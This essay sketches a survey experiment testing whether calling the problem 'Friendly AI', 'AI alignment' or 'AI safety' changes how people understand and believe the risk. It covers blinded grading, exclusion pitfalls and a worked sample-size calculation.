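Researchers who work on Friendly AI want to make sure that a machine far more capable than people would act for human benefit. They warn that such a machine could do terrible harm if its makers gave it the wrong goal, even without hating anyone.

A second group would read "AI alignment" in place of "Friendly AI", and a third "AI safety". A fourth should read "this problem", because the other names have associations of their own. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) says people often define AI safety as only or mainly about catastrophes. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) objects that this use implies that discrimination by AI is not a safety matter for the people it affects. If "AI safety" did better than "Friendly AI", the fourth group's answers would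 be needed to tell whether "AI safety" had helped or "Friendly AI" had done harm.

Participants would first write, in their own words, what the researchers are worried about. Graders who didn't know which name each person had seen would mark the answers, counting "rude chatbots" and "robots that hate us" as confusion.

Next, everyone would rate how likely a machine far more capable than people would be to harm them if its makers gave it the wrong goal. This question must leave out the name, or the groups would be answering different questions. Finally, they would rate the author's credibility and choose whether to read the rest of the article. Counting how many keep reading would help detect dismissal, which people may be too polite to admit in a survey.

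Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine reading questions right. That was reasonable for their purpose, but here it would exclude the confused people the experiment is meant to count. Researchers should also compare belief across whole groups, not just among those who understood. If "Friendly AI" baffled everybody except science fiction enthusiasts, who already believe in the danger, it would look like the most persuasive name among people who understood the paragraph.

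The paragraph may also explain too much. If Langer and colleagues are right that descriptions weaken the effect of labels, a second version of the experiment should show people only a headline.

The experiment would need a lot of people. Suppose 50% understand the paragraph under one name and 55% under another. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the "power" of the test) and no more than a 5% chance of reporting one that isn't there. The number needed in each group is then roughly:

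(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 1,560

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no answers vary from person to person. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting small effects requires large groups. A change from 50% to 60% would need fewer than 400 people per group.

Four groups of 1,560 make 6,240 people. Comparing "Friendly AI" with each of the other three versions takes three tests, and each could produce a false result by chance. A cautious researcher would therefore divide the 5% limit by three, which raises the requirement to about 2,080 per group, or 8,320 in all. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that across their three experiments, so an experiment of this size is feasible.

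An experiment on wording would be harder to run on the people Muehlhauser most wanted to reach. The survey about alignment included 111 AI experts. If researchers split that many experts into two groups, they could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 25 percentage points. Members of the public are easier to recruit, but they may react differently from a professor or a government official. An experiment today also couldn't show how "Friendly AI" sounded in 2001 or 2014, because many participants would have talked to a chatbot with a friendly manner.
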